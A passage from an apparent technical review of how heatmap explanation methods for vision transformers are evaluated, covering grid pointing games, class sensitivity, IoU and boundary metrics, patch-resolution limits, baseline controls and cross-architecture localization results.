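The published figures allow a rough check. Let $\pi$ be the share of the image that the annotation covers and $m$ the share that rollout marks. With precision $P$ (the correct share of the marked area), recall $R$ (the share of the annotation found) and pixel accuracy $a$,

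$$R\pi = Pm, \qquad m(1-P) + \pi(1-R) = 1-a.$$

Solving for $\pi$ and $m$ gives the first two rows below. The third row, $m\pi/(m+\pi-m\pi)$, is the IoU that a region of the same size would get if its position were unrelated to the object's. All three rows are approximate because the published figures are averages over images.

| | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated share of the image | 54% | 16% |
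| Share marked by rollout | 34% | 7% |
| IoU expected by chance | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Actual IoU | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The chance score falls by about the same factor as the actual score. Object size and marked area are therefore enough to explain most of the drop, even if rollout got no worse at finding the target.

How much the smaller objects and the smaller marked area each lower the chance score depends on which is changed first. Shrinking the objects first lowers it from 0.26 to 0.12, and then shrinking the marked area lowers it to 0.05. Shrinking the marked area first lowers it from 0.26 to 0.07. The threshold matters because one very bright patch can leave the rest of the object below half of the maximum. The annotations may also differ, with boxes for ImageNet and masks for VOC, because the ImageNet share is close to that of the boxes in Nishankar and colleagues' images and the VOC share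 is close to that of their masks.

Having several objects in an image could still affect the score. A map that perfectly covered two equally large animals would score 0.5 for each, so a lack of class separation could halve the score in such an image, but it couldn't explain a fivefold drop on its own. To isolate this effect, an evaluator can mark as many patches as the object covers, group the images by object size, and compare the score for the target with the score for all labelled objects combined. Tiling equally large pictures into a grid can also control the size.

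### Class-specific methods tested on only one class

Some methods use class gradients but have no published results from changing the target class on the same image. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) applies rollout to each attention head separately and keeps only scores well above that head's average. This version, RFEM, ignores the class, but a second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention by class gradients.

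The evaluation compared the maps with records of where people looked, and included deletion, insertion and stability tests. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the class gradients raised the correlation with people's gaze from 0.45 to 0.49. On ImageNet, they raised a deletion score from 8.05 to 8.33, with standard deviations above 1. A method that ignores the class can therefore score close to a class-specific one in these tests. The gaze records are also the same for every target class, so they can't show whether a map changes with the class.

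The abstract of *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) claims competitive class sensitivity for a method that weights attention by gradients and skips early layers. Its four measures are agreement with the model's output, stability under small changes to the image, concentration of the map, and response to randomized model weights, none of which involves a second target class.

The sign in FocusViT's formula is also unclear. The formula keeps the positive part of attention multiplied by the gradient of "the loss", although the text elsewhere refers to class logits. If this is the usual training loss, $-\log p_c$, a positive gradient means that more attention would lower the probability of the target class, and the map would highlight evidence against the class it is supposed to explain. One could check this quickly by running the code on a photograph of a cat and a dog, with each as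 the target in turn.

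## Testing class separation with grids of images

Photographs with two labelled objects are scarce, and the objects in them often differ in size or share visual evidence. The grid pointing game tiles photographs of single objects into one test image, so every class fills the same area. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) used 3 by 3 grids to test convolutional networks. Tests on transformers usually use 2 by 2 grids.

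### Scoring a grid

The evaluator picks photographs that the model classifies correctly and confidently on their own, tiles four of different classes, and makes a heatmap for one of those classes. The score is the positive attribution in that class's tile divided by all the positive attribution in the grid:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{tile } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in \text{tile } j} A^+(p)},$$

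where $A^+(p)$ is the attribution at pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose the tiles show a tiger cat, a boxer, a forklift and a digital clock, and the positive attribution in the "tiger cat" map totals 6, 2, 1 and 1 in those tiles. The score is 6/10, or 60%, so the cat's tile has 4.5 times as much attribution as the average of the others. A perfect map scores 100%, and a uniform map scores 25%.

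A method that ignores the class also averages exactly 25%, however uneven its map. If it assigned the four tiles attributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1 whichever class was being explained, it would score 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Rollout ignores the class, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives it a score of 25% for every model. The average is 25% only if the evaluator explains all four classes. Explaining only the class of the most eye-catching tile would reward a method that always highlights that tile.

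Each tile includes the background of its photograph, so a map can highlight the grass behind a dog without lowering its score. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, consider this an advantage over bounding boxes because networks also use context. However, the score therefore does not measure how precisely a map follows an object's boundary.

The score counts only positive attributions, so noise can lower it. Suppose the cat's tile contains attributions of +10 and −4, and each of the other three tiles contains +8 and −8. The net attribution is 6 for the cat and zero elsewhere, but the score is 10/34, or 29%. Blurring the map first lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. On VGG11, a convolutional network, Rao and colleagues found that a large blur raised Integrated Gradients' score above Grad-CAM's. Scores from papers that blur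 differently are therefore not comparable.

### Cutting off the other tiles

The score treats all positive attribution outside the target tile as an error, but the model may have used those tiles. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. Covering parts of one dog changed the model's score for the other breed, probably because the two share simple features. A heatmap that highlights both dogs could therefore be correct.

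DiFull and DiPart are two stricter tests for convolutional networks that turn an image into a grid of feature vectors and then average over the grid to score each class. In DiFull, the four photographs go through the network separately, and each gets its own average and class scores. The other tiles can't affect the target score, so any attribution to them must be wrong. DiPart runs the whole grid through the network together and separates only the averaging, so tiles can still have some influence on each other across their borders.

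Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class, even when it didn't affect the score. Grad-CAM failed this test because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients did almost perfectly, since the gradient for a disconnected tile is zero. In the ordinary grid game, however, the pixel maps from these two methods were nearly as likely to put positive attribution outside the right tile as inside it.

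Passing DiFull is not evidence that a method separates classes. If a score depends only on the cat's tile, its gradient is confined to that tile whether the class is "tiger cat" or "boxer". DiFull also can't show whether the attribution inside the tile is correct.

### The difficulty with global attention

DiFull appears to have no published version for a ViT with global attention. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of Rao and colleagues' paper, again builds DiFull from separate passes through a network's spatial layers. In a ViT, attention mixes the tiles in the first layer, so averaging over one tile's patch tokens, as in DiPart, would barely separate them.

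An evaluator could block attention between tiles and give each tile its own class token. This would disconnect the tiles, because the other operations in a standard ViT handle each token separately. But it would amount to running the model on four separate pictures, so many methods would pass automatically. Even rollout would score 100%, because all the attention weights between tiles would be zero. The test would also remove the global attention that makes a ViT's heatmap hard to interpret.

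Böhle, Singh and colleagues argue that a tiled picture is much further out of distribution for a ViT than for a convolutional network, because global attention exposes every layer to the artificial layout. As a partial solution, they moved a 224-pixel window across a 448-pixel grid in steps of 112 pixels. Of the nine windows, four show a single photograph, four show halves of two, and one shows a quarter of each of the four. Five windows contain no part of the target's photograph, so any positive attribution in them lowers the score.

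Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, instead shrank the whole grid to 224 pixels wide. This takes one run of the model, but each photograph is then only 112 pixels wide, or seven patches in a model with 16-pixel patches.

### DAVE's results

The main text of *DAVE* describes its grid score as a test of whether the map's highest point falls inside the object's region. The formula in its appendix is the share of positive attribution defined above, averaged over 500 grids of 2 by 2. The two can differ widely. A map with tile totals of 4, 2, 2 and 2 scores 40% as a share, but its highest point could still be in the right tile every time. These are the shares, in percent:

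| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 29.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer's method | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

DAVE has the highest score on all four models. Its lead over the next-best method is 8 points on DeiT-B and 12 on DeiT-III-B, but less than 2 on ViT-B and DINO-B, and the paper gives no margins of error. On DeiT-III-B, DAVE assigns the target tile nearly six times as much attribution as the average of the other tiles, compared with only about 1.3 times for input × gradient. The appendix doesn't mention blurring, so noise may partly explain the low scores of the pixel-level gradient methods. It also doesn't specify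 how the grids were fitted to models that take 224-pixel images.

*DAVE* also measured the share of positive attribution inside the object's bounding box on ordinary photographs, and the order of the methods changes:

| Method | ViT-B, right tile | ViT-B, inside box | DINO-B, right tile | DINO-B, inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 80.1 | 29.0 | 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 76.0 |
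| Chefer's method | 55.0 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 81.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 78.6 | 51.3 | 83.4 |

On DINO-B, LeGrad puts 82% of its attribution inside the object's bounding box but only 29% in the correct grid tile. It locates objects well, but its map hardly changes with the class being explained. On ViT-B, AttnLRP scores 11 points higher than LeGrad on the grids but 19 points lower on the boxes. A good box score on photographs with one main object is therefore poor evidence that a method separates classes.

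### The same predictions with different scores

DINO learns without class labels, so *DAVE* added a single-layer classifier, trained it with cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), and left the rest of the model unchanged. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Probe* that how this last layer is trained can change the grid score dramatically.

Adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the logits of an image by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss unchanged. The heatmaps can still change. Suppose the "tiger cat" map from the earlier example has one value per tile, and the added vector contributes equally to each tile:

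| Added to each tile | Resulting map | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 16, 12, 11, 11 | 32% |
| −1 | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 83% |

Gairola and colleagues constructed two such classifiers for a real model. Their predictions were identical, but their LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

Binary cross-entropy treats each class separately, so it penalizes a classifier for raising the logits of the wrong classes. Retraining only the last layer with this loss raised the score of Chefer's method from 34% to 50% on a supervised ViT, from 31% to 43% on DINO, and from 48% to 52% on MoCo v3, another ViT trained without labels. Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

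Rollout's scores also rose, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. The new classifier can't have caused this directly, because rollout doesn't use the classifier and the attention tables were fixed. The classifiers may have been confident about different photographs, which would have changed the grids. The 4-point gain on MoCo v3 is within the range of rollout's increases, so it can't confidently be credited to the loss. The gains of 12 and 16 points are stronger evidence that the loss helped.

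The two papers' scores also differ for Chefer's method on DINO with a cross-entropy classifier. Gairola and colleagues report 31% and *DAVE* reports 50%, a much larger gap than most of those between methods within *DAVE*. Grid scores are therefore useful for ranking methods on the same classifier and the same grids, but not for comparing numbers across papers.

A contrastive map, which here would explain the target logit minus the average of all logits, removes the arbitrary shift.

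### B-cos transformers

B-cos networks are built so that their own calculations provide the heatmap. An ordinary neuron multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results, which equals $\|w\|\|x\|\cos(x,w)$. It can produce a large output for a poorly matching input if its weights are large enough. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the cosine to a power $B$:

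$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x,w)\big).$$

With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.9 gives 81% of the maximum output, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 9%. The weights therefore have to resemble the patterns in the input to produce a high score for the right class.

As in DAVE's decomposition, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix $W(x)$. The map for class $c$ is row $c$ of $W(x)$ multiplied by the image, pixel by pixel. Its values add up to the class's logit, apart from the contribution of the position vectors. Like a DAVE map, it leaves out how $W(x)$ would change with the image.

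*DAVE* includes results for two B-cos transformers, one of which has four convolutional layers (a "stem") before its first attention layer:

| Method | B-cos ViT | B-cos ViT with stem |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.0 | 57.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| The model's own map | 79.7 | 87.7 |
| DAVE | 84.0 | 88.4 |

With sliding windows, Böhle and colleagues had measured 74.6% and 86.5% for models' own maps at this size. They suggest that the stem helps because attention starts from more meaningful features and is less likely to mix patches that only look alike. Without a stem, the base-size model was 0.9 points less accurate than an ordinary ViT trained the same way, but the smallest model lost 10.3 points.

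Input × gradient scores about 30% on ordinary ViTs and 55% on B-cos models, so the choice of model can affect the score as much as the choice of heatmap method. Part of the advantage comes from the loss, because B-cos models normally train with binary cross-entropy. Gairola and colleagues compared the two losses on a supervised B-cos ViT, and the model's own maps scored 61% with ordinary cross-entropy and 84% with the binary version.

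On a B-cos model, DAVE's first step is essentially the same calculation as the model's own map. Most of DAVE's gain over that map in the table, 4.3 points without the stem and 0.8 with it, therefore comes from averaging over moved and noisy pictures.

Some evidence for B-cos maps comes from outside the grid game. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, deleted one patch at a time and checked whether the drops in the logit matched the heatmap. Models designed to be explainable, including a B-cos network, did better than standard ones. The B-cos network was convolutional, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

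### Interpreting high and low scores

A method that ignores the target class cannot average well above 25% over all four classes. Other conclusions depend on how the model handles a tiled picture.

Tiled pictures are unlike the training images, so the model may fail to recognise a photograph that it classified confidently on its own. A low score could reflect that failure instead of a bad heatmap. To check for this, the evaluator can compare each class's logit in the grid with its logit for the photograph alone, and report grids with a sharp drop separately. A high score shows that the map followed the class on these pictures, but real scenes may be harder. The tiles never overlap, and a random draw of classes is more likely to put a cat beside a forklift than beside a similar animal. Choosing only confident predictions also makes the test easier. Hesse and colleagues warn that this choice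 introduces selection bias in deletion tests, and the same concern applies here.

Position vectors cause a related problem, because in a shrunken grid the vectors that normally mark the top-left quarter of a scene cover an entire photograph. This could disrupt recognition and lower every method's score. It is unlikely to explain a high score, because a fixed preference for certain positions would give an average score of 25% over the four classes.

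The most serious objection is that a ViT may use the other tiles. If the boxer's fur raises the "tiger cat" logit, a faithful map has to highlight some of that fur and loses points. A method that leaves out this influence gains points, so a high score can be misleading, and even a segmentation program that did not use the classifier would score 100%.

The evaluator can check this by removing the boxer tile's tokens and running the model again. If the "tiger cat" logit falls from 8 to 6, the tile contributed, and a map with no attribution there omits that contribution. If the logit doesn't change, positive attribution in that tile is probably a mistake, unless another tile supplies the same evidence.

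## Measuring how closely a heatmap matches an object's outline

To test boundary precision, the evaluator needs ordinary photographs with the object marked by a box or mask, because grid scores don't measure it. Measures range from checking a single pixel to comparing two contours, and ViT studies mostly use the more lenient ones.

In the formulas below, $G$ is the set of pixels inside the annotated box or mask, and $\pi$ is the fraction of the image that $G$ covers. $P$ is the set of pixels whose heatmap values exceed a threshold.

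### From one pixel to the whole map

The Pointing Game measures how often the map's highest point lies in $G$. A random point scores $\pi$ on average. With the large boxes of Nishankar and colleagues, this average is 0.59, and their random points scored 0.61. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so almost any compact map with a central peak scores far above a random point.

Some versions are even easier. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) used a common software default that counts a miss of up to 15 pixels as a hit. On a 224-pixel image, a centred square box covering 59% of the area is 172 pixels wide, and adding a 15-pixel margin raises the chance level to about 81%. The way software breaks ties also affects the score. In a uniform map, all 50,176 pixels have the same value, so software that returns the first of them always points to the top-left corner.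 Breaking ties at random avoids this.

The energy-based pointing game uses all the positive attribution $A^+$:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} A^+_p}{\sum_{p} A^+_p}.$$

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) computed this metric on boxes, and Nishankar and colleagues computed it on masks. A uniform map again scores $\pi$, which is 0.18 for those masks. The metric typically fails when a map is too small, because a single bright spot on the cat's nose scores 1, the same as a perfect silhouette.

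### Rankings and yes-or-no masks

Average precision (AP) penalizes that spot if it leaves the rest of the cat no brighter than the background. It goes through the object's pixels and asks, for each one, what share of the pixels at least as bright also belong to the object:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p\in G}\frac{|\{q\in G: A_q\ge A_p\}|}{|\{q: A_q\ge A_p\}|}.$$

A random ordering scores about $\pi$. AP needs no threshold, but it ignores how much the pixel values differ. A map with 0.51 on the cat and 0.50 everywhere else scores 1, although a viewer would see an almost even grey.

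The remaining measures compare $P$ with $G$ directly. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two agree, and

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}.$$

A heatmap that marks nothing can still have high pixel accuracy. If the object covers 18% of the picture, an empty map is 82% accurate. Tossing a coin for each pixel gives about 50% whatever the object's size, so the 51% that Chefer and colleagues measured for standard LRP is only about one percentage point better than chance.

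An empty map has an IoU of zero, and a map that marks the whole image has an IoU of $\pi$. A mask drawn without regard to the object's position has an expected IoU of at most $\pi$, so this is the chance level to beat. Some evaluations average IoU over images, while others average the object's IoU with the background's, so their results aren't directly comparable. In the 18% example, an empty map scores 0 under the first method and 0.41 under the second.

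Many studies, including *ViTmiX* (2024), report the F1 score alongside IoU. For a single image, F1 equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so both scores always rank heatmaps in the same order, and agreement between them is not extra evidence.

A looser variant draws a box around the marked region and counts the map as correct if that box and the annotated box have an IoU above 0.5. A map that marks the whole image is therefore counted as correct whenever the annotated box covers more than half of the image. The drawn box also loses the outline, since a thin cross and a solid rectangle can have the same box. *Attention Guided CAM* turned its thresholded ViT maps into boxes before scoring them.

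### The ImageNet-Segmentation protocol

Chefer and colleagues evaluated ViT-Base heatmaps on the 4,276 images with object masks in ImageNet-Segmentation, which span 445 categories. They enlarged each map to the size of the photograph and marked every pixel whose value was above the map's mean. They reported pixel accuracy and mean IoU for the thresholded maps, and mean AP for the maps before thresholding. Later ViT papers have adapted this protocol.

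The masks have only one foreground, so a method isn't penalized for ignoring the target class. Rollout had a mean IoU of 55.4%, compared with 40.8% for Grad-CAM. The results table has no row for a random or centred map.

Thresholding at the mean is useful because the mask stays the same when the map is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to it, since the mean moves along with the values. The common alternative, rescaling the map and thresholding at 0.5, makes the mask depend on the single highest and lowest pixels.

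Bousselham and colleagues used the 0.5 threshold on the same 4,276 images, and rollout's mean IoU was 40.6% instead of 55.4%. They also used a different model, a version of CLIP. Rollout's mean AP, which involves no threshold, fell too, from 84.8% to 74.5%, so something besides the threshold, most likely the model, must account for some of the difference.

### One map, many scores

A made-up map can isolate the effect of these choices. Suppose the cat covers exactly 40 of the 196 patches. The "tiger cat" map gives 1.0 to the four patches on its face and 0.4 to the other 36. It gives 0.2 to 20 patches of carpet, −1.0 to 10 patches of a dog, and zero to the remaining 126. With the negative values set to zero, the threshold alone moves the IoU from 0.10 to 1:

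| Rule for marking patches | Patches marked | IoU with the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 4 | 0.10 |
| The 20 highest (about 10% of the image) | 20 | 0.50 |
| Above the map's mean, 0.11 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Otsu's method | 40 | 1.00 |

*ViTmiX* uses Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best splits the heatmap's values into two groups. It works perfectly here, but it would have marked only the face if the rest of the cat had been much dimmer.

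The treatment of negative values matters just as much. In the next table the threshold stays at 0.5:

| Treatment of the map | IoU | Energy inside the mask | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative values to zero | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Rescale the signed map to run from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Take absolute values | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Rescaling the signed map raises the 126 neutral patches from zero to 0.5, so they hold most of the "energy". Because 0.5 is also the threshold, a tiny upward shift would mark them all and cut the IoU from 0.67 to 0.22. Taking absolute values makes the dog as bright as the cat's face. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values and then rescaled every map, which treats all methods the same way but penalizes signed methods for showing contrary evidence outside the object.

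The marked area depends on how the heatmap is enlarged. If one patch has a value of 1 and its neighbours have 0, copying each patch's value to all its pixels marks exactly one patch. Bilinear interpolation with a threshold of 0.5 marks a rounded spot with 61% of that area, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 increases it to 161%. Maps made of scattered bright patches are therefore the most sensitive to the enlargement method.

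There are several ways to reduce the problems caused by the choice of threshold. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* chose its threshold on held-out images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, marked a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked pixels. This makes the scale of the map's values irrelevant, but it marks pixels even when the map has no real signal. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, gave every method the same marked area on each image. They took that area from their own method's output, so the comparison measures the other methods' precision at that size, not at the size that suits them best. Plotting IoU against the marked area would show both.

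### The limit set by patches

Even a method with perfect knowledge of the object can't trace it exactly if it has to mark whole patches. Take a square object 112 pixels wide in the centre of a 224-pixel photograph. It begins at pixel 56, which is 8 pixels past a line of the 16-pixel grid, so it overlaps 8 patches in each direction even though it is only 7 patches wide. Marking all 64 of these patches gives a 128-pixel square:

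$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{112^2}{128^2} = \frac{12{,}544}{16{,}384} \approx 0.77.$$

Every marked patch touches the object, but 23% of the marked area is background. Leaving out the four corner patches, which are three-quarters background, raises the IoU to 0.79, the highest value any choice of whole patches can reach.

On a 7 by 7 grid, such as the last stage of Swin, the cells are 32 pixels wide, and the same square reaches 8 pixels into an extra cell on every side. It touches 5 by 5 cells, and marking them all gives $112^2/160^2 = 0.49$. Marking only the 9 cells that lie completely inside it gives 0.73. The score also depends heavily on the square's position. If the square began 8 pixels after a grid line instead of 8 pixels before one, it would touch only 4 by 4 cells, and marking them all would give 0.77 again.

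The limit is lower for small objects:

| Width of centred square | 14 by 14 grid: all cells touched | 14 by 14: best choice | 7 by 7 grid: all cells touched | 7 by 7: best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 112 pixels | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 176 pixels | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

A method that scores 0.60 on small objects could be close to the highest score possible with whole patches, while the same score on large objects leaves a lot of room for improvement. An evaluator can compute this limit for a real data set by converting each true mask to the model's grid and scoring the result.

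Interpolation doesn't reliably get around the limit. A contour in the enlarged map can run through the middle of a patch, but its position depends on attribution scores, which measure evidence rather than how much of the patch the object covers. Suppose a straight edge of the cat cuts a patch in half, and the patch on the inner side scores 1 and the one on the outer side 0. If the divided patch scores exactly 0.5, the interpolated map crosses 0.5 at the true edge. If the divided patch shows a distinctive ear and scores 0.9, the contour moves 7 pixels outwards. If it shows plain fur and scores 0.1, the contour moves 7 pixels inwards. The contour is equally smooth in all three cases. The patch's score also doesn't indicate which half of the patch the cat occupies, so the contour can't show this either.

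Finer detail requires new measurements. The position of the patch grid is arbitrary, but moving it changes what the tokens contain near an object's edge (Ercan, 2026, *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*). Ercan ran models with the grid in four positions, half a patch apart, and averaged the realigned outputs. On street scenes, a segmentation score for the area within 5 pixels of a boundary rose from 30.7 to 31.6 with one model and from 24.5 to 26.4 with another. Ercan tested segmentation outputs, not heatmaps, and the gains are small for four times the computation.

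Tredowicz and colleagues applied the same idea to explanations by shifting the image in steps of 4 pixels and interleaving the tokens from 16 runs into a 56 by 56 grid. Each token still describes a patch 16 pixels wide, so the closer spacing doesn't give true 4-pixel resolution. They report that 28% of the area their method uses lies in specks smaller than a token. On Swin-B, which has 32-pixel cells, the regions failed to follow the object.

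### Measuring only near the outline

Ordinary IoU counts every pixel equally, and a large object has far more pixels inside it than along its edge. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) compares two objects, each outlined twice by different annotators, with similar discrepancies along the edges. The two outlines of a large fridge had an IoU of 0.97, and those of a small wing had an IoU of 0.81.

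Boundary measures ignore most of the interior. The boundary F-score compares the contour of $P$ with the contour of $G$. Precision $p_c$ is the share of the heatmap's contour that lies within a distance $d$ of the true one, and recall $r_c$ is the share of the true contour that lies within $d$ of the heatmap's:

$$F = \frac{2\,p_c\,r_c}{p_c+r_c}.$$

*When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3* (2026) describes a standard version from video segmentation that sets $d$ to 0.8% of the image's diagonal, rounded up, which is 3 pixels for a 224×224 image.

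Boundary IoU, which Cheng and colleagues introduced, keeps the pixels of each mask that lie within $d$ of that mask's own contour and computes the IoU of the two resulting bands:

$$\text{Boundary IoU} = \frac{|B_G\cap B_P|}{|B_G\cup B_P|},$$

where $B_G$ is the band just inside the object's outline and $B_P$ the band just inside the outline of the marked region. They recommend 2% of the diagonal for images like those in COCO, because the median score between two expert annotators is then above 0.9. A mask whose contour is nowhere near the object's scores zero on both measures.

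No published study of ViT heatmaps appears to have used either measure, so claims that a ViT explanation has sharp or precise boundaries rest on example pictures or on scores that mostly count interior pixels.

In the centred-square example, the 64-patch mask has an IoU of 0.77 but extends 8 pixels beyond the object on every side. For a 224-pixel image, the recommended $d$ is about 6 pixels, so the two bands don't overlap and the Boundary IoU is 0. The F-score is also 0 at tolerances up to 7 pixels, then jumps to 0.93 at 8 pixels. Cheng and colleagues saw the same abrupt jumps in their simulations and consider them a weakness of the F-score.

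They also tested the effect of coarse grids by shrinking the true masks of COCO objects to 28 by 28 cells per object, enlarging them with bilinear interpolation, and thresholding them. For large objects, the detection score was 95.0 out of 100 with ordinary IoU but 73.0 with Boundary IoU. A ViT-Base map is even coarser, with only 14 by 14 cells for the whole photograph.

An older measure, trimap IoU, computes IoU only in a band around the true contour. A heatmap that marks the whole image scores nearly 0.5 (about 0.47 for the centred square), because the inner half of the band lies inside the object. Boundary IoU avoids this problem, but it gives a score of 1 to a hollow ring that follows the inside of the outline. Gradient maps often trace edges, so this could easily happen with real heatmaps. Cheng and colleagues suggest reporting the lower of ordinary IoU and Boundary IoU, which penalises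 the ring.

For heatmaps, it makes sense to report Boundary IoU at several distances, such as 3, 8 and 16 pixels. Patch-level methods will score near zero at the smallest distance, and the larger ones show whether the contour is at least in the right patch.

### Controls that do not use the model

A score means little until we know what one could get without looking at the classifier. Every report needs at least a random point for the Pointing Game, a uniform map, a blob at the centre of the image, and a segmentation made without the classifier. The centred square gives an idea of how these compare with the patch mask:

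| Map | Energy inside the mask | Pixel accuracy | IoU | Boundary IoU, $d$ = 2% of diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with everything marked | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All 64 patches the object touches | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Centred disk with the object's area | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 | About 0.17 |
| Perfect segmentation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The disk beats the patch mask in every column, although drawing it required only the object's size, with no model or photograph. The example favours the disk because the object is compact and centred, but many ImageNet photographs are similar. Tredowicz and colleagues compared their regions with centred disks of equal area. On beagles, 95.7% of the disk's area fell inside the annotated box, against 95.0% for their method, so the beagle result alone could not show that the method located anything. On school buses the disk did worse, with 81.6%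 against 94.7%.

A Gaussian blob is more flexible than a disk because its values fall off gradually, so it also works for AP and the energy-based score. The evaluator must choose its width using separate images. Otherwise, they could tune the control but not the heatmaps to the test set, or the reverse.

For the last control, a general segmentation model picks out the most prominent object, and the evaluator scores the resulting mask as if it were a heatmap. This shows how high a score is possible just from recognising objects in the photograph. If the segmentation scores 0.85, then a heatmap method's score of 0.60, or even 0.85, doesn't demonstrate that its heatmaps reflect anything about the classifier.

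### Finding objects or finding reasons

Classifiers can give the same photograph a "tiger cat" score for different reasons, but the cat's outline is the same for all of them. Suppose one classifier relies on the ears and another on the striped flank. A heatmap method that traces the whole cat perfectly for both would get the highest possible score for matching the outline each time, without showing how the two models differ.

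A classifier's decision may also depend on regions outside the object. When Tredowicz and colleagues looked for regions that predict a ViT's "school bus" decisions, they found six useful groups. Five were parts of the bus, such as windows and wheels, and the sixth was the road beneath it. If the classifier uses the road, trimming the heatmap to the bus would improve its outline score but make it a worse explanation.

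## Localization results across methods and architectures

Much of the evidence about which heatmaps locate objects well comes from convolutional networks or the original ViT. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a benchmark to test whether it holds for newer transformers. They ran 13 methods on eight pretrained models, using the same 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs each time, and explained the class each model predicted.

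The evaluation uses only the predicted class, so it doesn't penalize methods that ignore the target class. It also takes absolute values, which discards the sign of the evidence. The results are useful for comparing how well methods locate objects, but they can't show whether a method can distinguish a cat from a dog beside it.

### The models

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 are the reference points. The other six models exchange information between tokens in different ways:

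| Model | Exchange of information |
|---|---|
| Swin-B | Windowed attention, inside small windows that shift between layers |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Spatial-reduction attention: each token draws on the whole picture, but through a shrunken grid of keys and values |
| MaxViT-S | Attention inside local blocks, alternating with attention over a sparse grid that spans the picture |
| MobileViT-v2 | A mixture of convolutions and attention |
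| EfficientViT-B1 and B2 | Linear attention |

Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. Linear attention drops the softmax, which allows the model to multiply in a cheaper order:

$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)\left(\sum_j \phi(k_j)^{\top} v_j\right)}{\phi(q_i)\sum_j \phi(k_j)^{\top}},$$

where $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the query, key and value vectors and $\phi$ is a simple function that removes negative values. The sum in brackets is the same for every token, so the model computes it only once.

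### Box scores and mask scores

The benchmark scored every method with the Pointing Game on bounding boxes. It also scored six gradient and Grad-CAM-type methods by the share of each map's weight inside the object's mask. One of these, VarGrad, works like SmoothGrad but maps the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

| Model | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, weight in mask | Multiple of chance (mask) | VarGrad, weight in mask |
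|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 3.2 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 3.1 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 2.8 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.3 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.57 |

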